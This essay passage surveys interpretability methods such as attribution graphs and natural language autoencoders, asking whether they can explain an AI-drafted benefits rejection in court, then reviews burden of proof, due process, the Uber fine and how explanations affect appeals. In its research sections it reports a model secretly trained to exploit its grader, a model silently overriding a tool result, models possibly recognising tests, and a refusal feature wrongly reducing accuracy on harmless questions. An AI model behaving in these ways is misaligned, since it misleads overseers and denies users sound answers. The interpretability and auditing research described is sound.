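Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find what causes a model's response. For a chosen prompt and response, software estimates how strongly each feature influenced later features and the response itself. These estimates form an attribution graph, a map of the model's internal steps. Researchers can check the graph by suppressing a feature in the running model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to study how a model handled a wrong result from a tool. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's when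 it wrote the answer. The model was right in this case, but a model might equally ignore the income in the city's records, write down its own figure, and leave the caseworker to assume that the figure came from the records.

Researchers can also look for one mechanism behind many errors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement that suggested the user meant to cause harm reduced accuracy to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The researchers found that features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a change inside the model reversed most of the errors. In principle, an expert could use the same method to look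 for a mechanism that links a writer's mistakes to disbelief.

The labels on a graph can still mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that seemed to represent the colour green. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature concerned the codes that web designers use for colours. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in ten groups of similar ones by how likely each was to affect the response. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 with the usual examples of what activates a feature. The score improved to 0.355 with details of the words each feature promotes and the other features it influences. These are preliminary results on a few examples, but they suggest that a court should not accept a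 feature's label as evidence of its effect without an experiment.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The figure predates the current tools, but a city could not promise every recipient an explanation from a method with that success rate.

When circuit tracing works and an experiment confirms the result, it comes closer than the other internal methods to giving a person what they need to contest a decision. But it requires specialists and access to the model's internals, so it would make more sense in a test case that affects thousands of people than in a dispute over one appointment. Because one graph explains only one response, a researcher assessing validity has to repeat the analysis across many cases, as Anthropic did with the 129 questions.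 A caseworker who approves drafts all day doesn't have time to use circuit tracing.

### Translating internal activity into text

The newest of the four sources produces plain sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Engineers train both to reduce the average error:

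L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their error was 20% to 40% of *L*₀.

One of their cases resembles the recipient's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had inferred, from slight and misleading cues, that the user was a non-native speaker of English. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An auditor of the benefits office's model would look for this kind of inference about the people who write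 to it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can reveal such inferences when the model does not report them. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. For nearly all 32 wordings of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essays alone. An auditor might therefore learn as much from the strongest models by asking them, provided they answer honestly.

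The main weakness of NLAs is that some of their claims are made up. For a text about Korean history, an NLA's output may name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred at several points in the text were more reliable. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's internal reasoning is true.

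A description of a model's activation can contain enough accurate information to reconstruct the activation and still include false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) questions what the overall reconstruction score shows about individual claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

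Engineers have reduced but not eliminated invented claims in descriptions of model activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that limits the growth of such claims. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is safer for the provider but less useful to someone who wants to know what happened.

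### Whether these tools identify causes

Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test that closely resembles the recipient's complaint. They showed Qwen a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. They then asked another language model to judge from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Its judgments improved only during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the NLA that helped on most other tests did not help here. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

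Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result across a wider range of behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the record of another model's conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter that model's behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of the three improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

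This seems to be because the tools list what is present but rarely connect it. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But where the change did affect the behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims. For the benefits office, the tool might report "non-native writer" and "doubts about the excuse" without showing that one led to the other. The recipient could have pointed out both by reading her letter and the draft.

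By contrast, NLAs have succeeded in audits of models with implanted faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that engineers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that graded it. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, NLAs succeed in these audits because an implanted fault shows up as something strange that appears nowhere in the prompt, so a list of active concepts is enough to expose it. But the cause of an ordinary decision is usually in the prompt already, among many other things that had no effect.

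Defenders of NLAs say the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. The Russian answers are a good example. Karvonen and colleagues doubt even this use, because in all four published cases they examined, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But a cause is easier to guess once someone has described the behaviour well, and an auditor may not know which behaviour to describe.

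Their test also has a limit that matters for the law, because it covers only behaviour that a clean change to the prompt can explain. The researchers needed cases with a known answer. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such change exists, for example if an expert wanted to know whether a model behaved well in the city's trial because it had recognised the trial as a test. The tools' failure on easier cases suggests that they would also fail on these harder ones, but doesn't prove it.

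For now, translated activity can give leads to someone contesting a decision, but it is weak evidence of what caused it. It can support a validity study by revealing assumptions that nobody thought to test, but it cannot replace the test results.

### What the laboratories now use the tools for

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. It is having more success translating a model's activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors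 based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

A monitor can still be useful even if it is less reliable than a decision letter must be. Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts, and the writer's grammar affected the result in 50 of them. A monitor flags 30 of these and wrongly flags 95 others. Caseworkers then have to reread 125 drafts, which is a reasonable amount of work for the chance to correct 30 unfair ones. But the other 20 unfair drafts go out unless something else catches them, so the city would still need to compare results between groups.

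The city would also have to choose carefully what the monitor flags. If it flags every draft for which the model's activity indicates a non-native writer, it will mostly select letters by non-native writers, whether or not their grammar affected the draft. These people would then wait longer for a decision, so the safeguard would itself treat them differently. It would be better for software to correct the grammar of each flagged letter, rerun the model on it several times, and send a caseworker only the drafts that change.

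NLAs take too much computation to run on everything. They generate about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover a whole text of more than about 10,000 tokens. A recipient's file could easily be longer. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches of text, which takes less computation. Averaging helped detect invented facts that the model maintained over a whole passage, but it diluted signals that appeared at a single point. A prejudice triggered by one word in a letter could be such a signal.

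Which of these methods a city can use depends on the model it chooses. If it rents a closed model over the internet, it can change files, compare drafts and read whatever reasoning the provider shows it, but only the provider can examine the activations. With an open model, the city or a court's expert can examine them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained NLAs for several open models. The main stage of training one for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 processors. A city that wants to be able to have a model's activations examined must therefore choose an open model or secure the provider's cooperation in the contract.

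## Legal and safety consequences when the evidence falls short

Suppose the benefits office rented a closed language model, and the provider has since withdrawn the version that drafted the rejection. The recipient who thinks her grammar counted against her can no longer have an expert rerun that model on a corrected letter, so nobody can show why the model drafted a rejection. A court still has to decide her case, and it will apply rules about missing evidence that are much older than AI. Which side those rules favour depends on what she complains about.

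### The burden of proof

When the evidence is too weak to settle a case, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a proportionality test, that is usually the authority, once the person has shown an interference with a right. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because it gave the judges nothing they could check. The burden falls differently in other kinds of complaint.

| Complaint | Who loses if nobody can show how the model worked |
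|---|---|
| The measure limits a right disproportionately | Usually the authority |
| The authority breached the GDPR | The authority, which must be able to demonstrate that it complied |
| The model discriminated, under EU equality law | The affected person, unless she can show facts that suggest discrimination |
| The procedure was unfair, under US due process | The authority, if she shows that she had no fair chance to find an error |
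| The official made too few inquiries, under UK public law | The affected person, unless the inquiries were so poor as to be irrational |

A 1989 CJEU judgment on wages at the Danish company Danfoss could help the recipient, who suspects discrimination. Danfoss employees could not tell how the company set their pay. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The rule did not depend on bad faith, so it could also apply to a neural network whose provider has hidden nothing. A court might well accept as evidence group results like those in the benefits example, where correctly paid people in the minority faced far more checks than everyone else.

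She may not have such figures, because the city holds them. In 2012 the CJEU ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a judge could count a refusal to give her any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Both cases concerned employment, but the EU's directive on racial equality shifts the burden of proof in the same way and also covers social security, so a court could easily extend the reasoning to a benefits office.

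### Deference on technical questions

A favourable burden of proof helps little if judges accept whatever the city's engineers tell them. Courts often leave technical assessments to the authority because its staff know the subject better, but this makes sense only if those staff made an assessment. In 1991 the CJEU considered a case about an electron microscope that a Munich university had imported from Japan. The European Commission, on the advice of an expert group, had refused to exempt it from customs duty. The court accepted that the Commission had discretion in such a technical matter, but held that this made procedural guarantees all the more important. It declared the Commission's decision invalid, partly because the experts did not know the sciences the university needed the microscope for.

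On that reasoning, a city that bought its model based on a vendor's brochure has made no technical judgment that a court could defer to. South Wales Police were not much better placed in *Bridges*, since they had never tried to find out whether their software was biased. A city whose statisticians had compared several models on its own recipients could fairly ask a judge to defer on the sample size or the choice of error measure. But engineers have no special knowledge of whether a city may check one ethnic group four times as often as another, so the city could not ask for deference on that question.

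### Experts and closed hearings

A judge who is unwilling to defer can appoint an expert or hear the experts of both sides. The parties then need to see what the experts relied on. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that Article 6 of the European Convention requires a court to disclose all relevant documents it holds. They also note that no case law yet clarifies what this means when judges themselves use AI.

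Sometimes an authority wants to show the judge evidence but keep it from the other side. In a British closed hearing, a lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party, but generally may not discuss the case with her after reading the secret material. Parliament has allowed such hearings in ordinary civil cases only to protect national security, so the benefits office could not get one to protect its provider's trade secrets. It would have to ask for a confidentiality order instead.

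Closed hearings are a poor way to find factual mistakes. If a model used the wrong address, the affected person would notice at once, but her special advocate might not. An expert can find a flaw in the program without her help. A court that has to protect a secret can therefore give her the data and factors the model used, and show the code only to experts who promise confidentiality. It should first ask whether it needs the secret material at all. In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court held a closed hearing to read a secret judgment of the court below, and found nothing in it that could have affected the outcome.

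### What courts and regulators can order

Disclosure is the mildest order and is often enough if the information exists. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Some companies need more pressure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023) reports that a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay dismissed drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. A daily penalty works against a company that is hiding information. If nobody has the information, the penalty cannot produce it, though it may lead the company to switch to a model it can explain.

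If it is unclear whether the tool works for a certain group, the court would do better to order a new validation study. In *Ewert*, the prison service had to do this research if it wanted to keep using its tools. The court then has to decide what happens in the meantime. A benefits office can probably keep asking for payslips while it collects a year of results, but a prisoner whose release depends on the tool should not have to wait that long.

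Human review is the most common remedy in legislation and the easiest to do badly. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The evidence that explanations make reviewers more critical is weak. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with the help of an AI system. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% of the time with explanations of its fairness, a difference that was not statistically significant. These rates count agreement with right and wrong recommendations alike, so they don't show whether the explanations helped people tell the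 two apart.

Judges usually quash the decision or strike down the legal basis and leave the authority to find a replacement, as the Hague court did with SyRI, rather than order it to use a particular simpler model. The benefits office would lose little, because its scorecard finds nearly as many overpayments, but an authority with no adequate alternative would face something close to a ban.

### The fine on Uber

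Regulators can also impose fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

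The AP found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and had not told drivers enough about those decisions, as Article 13 requires when a company collects personal data. The AP's statement focuses on the lack of human involvement. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said its deputy chair, Monique Verdier. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the case, also writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations were automated decisions because no human took part in them.

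Explanation therefore played a secondary part. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the poor information. But a perfect explanation would not have cured the violation of Article 22, while a competent reviewer with real authority would have, even if the software had been opaque. There is also no sign that the software was hard to understand. A rule that deactivates drivers whose ratings stay below a threshold is about as interpretable as a rule can be. The reviewer could have read the customers' comments or looked at the route of a suspicious trip without knowing how a model works internally.

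Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, setting it at about 1.85% when the maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and it is not unusual for large GDPR fines to be reduced or annulled. The fine does not directly compensate the drivers, but a digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

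### Due process in the United States

American courts have no general proportionality test, but the Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. To decide how much process is due, courts use three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits were stopped without a prior hearing. The factors are the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure together with the probable value of other safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

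The factors can be written as an inequality, although the Supreme Court doesn't use one. An explanation is due if

(r₀ − r₁) · L > C

where r₀ is the risk of a wrong decision without the explanation, r₁ is the risk with it, L is what a wrong decision costs the person, and C is the cost of explaining. Suppose the city wrongly stops 10% of the payments it stops, and explanations would let people get enough mistakes corrected to reduce this to 7%. If a wrongly stopped benefit costs a family €3,000, an explanation is worth 0.03 × 3,000 = €90 on average, far more than €20 of a caseworker's time. An unfaithful explanation that corrects no mistakes is worth nothing on this test. If it persuades people with good cases to give up, so that r₁ rises to 11%, its value is −€30.

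The Court ruled against Eldridge in *Mathews*, finding a written procedure sufficient before payments stopped, partly because recipients were told the reasons for the proposed decision and could see all the information the agency relied on. A benefits office with an opaque model could not offer the same safeguard, so *Mathews* helps it less than the result suggests.

In 2017, a federal court in Texas applied due process to a secret algorithm. Houston schools had rated teachers with a "value-added" system, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress in tests. A private vendor calculated the scores, and Education Week (2017) reports that neither the teachers nor the district could see how it did so or verify the results. Ravitch (2017) reports in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that Houston dismissed 221 teachers in one year because of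 their scores.

In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the judge rejected the teachers' claim that the system used to score them was too inaccurate to be constitutional. The government needed only a rational basis for using it, and even an imprecise system can have one. This test is much like the suitability step, at which an authority rarely loses. But the judge allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Their expert had far more access to the computer code than any teacher could get, and still could not reproduce the scores. The school district did not audit the scores. It had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

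The judge compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over laboratory tests after the laboratory destroyed the samples. In both situations the employer relied on a test that nobody could repeat. If a public agency makes such decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the vendor's trade secrets alone. Under this reasoning, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for such decisions needs one that people can check.

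The case settled before trial, so there is no final ruling on the claim. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended the practice because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) had reached the opposite result, although the defendant had far more at stake. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge mentioned his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and sent him to prison for six years. The company behind COMPAS kept secret how the tool weighted the factors in its scores. Wisconsin's Supreme Court found no violation of due process, because Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used to produce the scores,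 and because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores.

The court did limit the tool's use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also receive a written warning that the tool's weights are secret, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool scores minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

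The judgments are compatible if the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence, since a low score in Houston could decide whether a teacher kept her job. But it is hard to accept that the score made no difference. A judge who has read "high risk" may be unable to say what sentence he would have given otherwise, and he can't tell from a warning how far to discount the score. Loomis could check the inputs, but that helped him only up to a point. A teacher in Houston could have confirmed every pupil's test results and still not have known whether the vendor's calculation was right.

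### The *Tameside* duty in the United Kingdom

Since February 2026, the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has generally permitted fully automated decisions, with exceptions for sensitive data, as long as the deployer provides certain safeguards. Under Article 22C, a person can obtain information about a significant automated decision, comment on it, have a human intervene and contest the result. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if the official mostly follows the AI system. Someone whose rejection a caseworker seriously considered before signing would therefore have fewer rights under Article 22C than someone who was rejected automatically.

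Huq thinks this gap can be partly filled by an older rule, that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils for them, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could organise a reasonable selection without the teachers.

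Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry includes checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the person's case. How much the official must check would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. For the drafted rejection, the city might have to ask whether anyone had tested the model on letters by non-native speakers, but probably not which internal features were active when the model wrote the draft. Validation therefore matters more than interpretability for meeting this duty, except where explaining how the model works is the only way to judge its reliability.

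The main obstacle is that courts demand little. An authority decides for itself what to investigate. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is adequate and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can be enough, because once an authority relies substantially on an AI system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

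Huq's reply is sound where the authority made no inquiries. It is less convincing where the authority asked the vendor, received a reassuring report about people in another country, and stopped there. That would be a poor inquiry, but a judge might hesitate to call it irrational. A claimant challenging such an authority would do better to rely on the equality duty, as the claimant in *Bridges* successfully did, or to bring a human rights claim, in which the court decides for itself whether the interference was proportionate.

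### The cost of demanding too much

A court that rejects a model for lack of evidence may leave people worse off. Suppose an opaque model helps social workers find 200 children in danger each year and the best interpretable one finds 190. If a court bars the opaque model because nobody can explain its individual flags, social workers may miss ten more children a year. The court will probably hear from parents who object to a visit, but not from those children. If the authority has no interpretable model ready, the work may return to officials who find still fewer children and cannot fully explain their choices either.

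The argument depends on the ten children being real. An authority that cannot explain its model should at least be able to show, with results from its own cases and after deployment, that the model is more accurate. If it has only the vendor's figures, a court has little reason to think that its order would do any harm.

Even when the advantage is real, a judge can often preserve it by limiting what officials do with the output. A flag could justify a social worker's visit to a family, but never the removal of a child. The visit produces evidence that the parents can see and dispute. This is better than requiring an explanation of every flag, because a provider facing that requirement may attach explanations that don't reflect how the system produced the flags.

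### How explanations affect trust and appeals

Demanding too little interpretability carries the opposite danger, that people accept a plausible explanation as proof that the decision was right. Research on how people react to AI decisions makes this a serious concern. A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that they had lost a court case in which the judge used AI. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, reports the results on seven-point scales.

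| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

People who received an explanation trusted the process more and were less inclined to appeal, though their average inclination to appeal was still above the middle of the scale. They were responding to an imagined case, and someone who had really lost might behave differently. Related experiments had similar results. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. In *Rejected by an AI?*, people judged a job rejection by an AI system with an explanation about as fair as one by a human without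 an explanation.

The Dublin experiment, as the press release describes it, did not test false explanations. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would notice a false explanation or be just as reassured by it. There is some reason to fear they would be reassured, because participants' feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a polite, well-written falsehood could produce the same feeling.

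A drop in appeals can be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose the city stops payments to 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them.

| What people receive | Appeals by the 100 wrongly treated | Appeals by the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| A reassuring but uninformative explanation | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A faithful explanation that people can check | 70 | 180 | 250 |

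Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, so a city that tracked only that number would see an improvement either way. But the uninformative explanation discourages everyone equally and leaves ten more mistakes in place, while the faithful one shows people with bad cases that they would lose and people with good cases what to dispute. If the city uses successful appeals to measure accuracy, an explanation that hides mistakes will make the model look better, and the city may then use the model for more decisions.

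An accurate explanation can also mislead. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested how well people judge faulty credit decisions, some based on wrong data and others on flawed logic. According to AFIA's summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data the system had used made it harder for people to spot wrong inputs but helped them challenge flawed logic. The same explanation can therefore help one customer and harm another, and the lender does not know in advance which mistake it has made.

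The problem is worse with language models, whose written reasoning reads fluently even when it leaves out a factor that changed the answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether an explanation must be faithful or a plausible approximation is enough, and argue that the answer depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. If the reason is to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation defeats it. An unfaithful explanation also fails if the reason is respect for the person's dignity, because a court that gives someone false reasons and benefits from her gratitude does not respect her, even if she feels respected.

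Courts should be wary of the same effect on themselves. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that the justice system in England and Wales is deploying AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public. A useful next experiment would repeat the Dublin study with some mistaken rulings and a fourth group whose explanation names the wrong factor. If that group trusted the rulings as much as the others did and appealed as rarely, courts could no longer treat trust or a low appeal rate as evidence that their explanations work.
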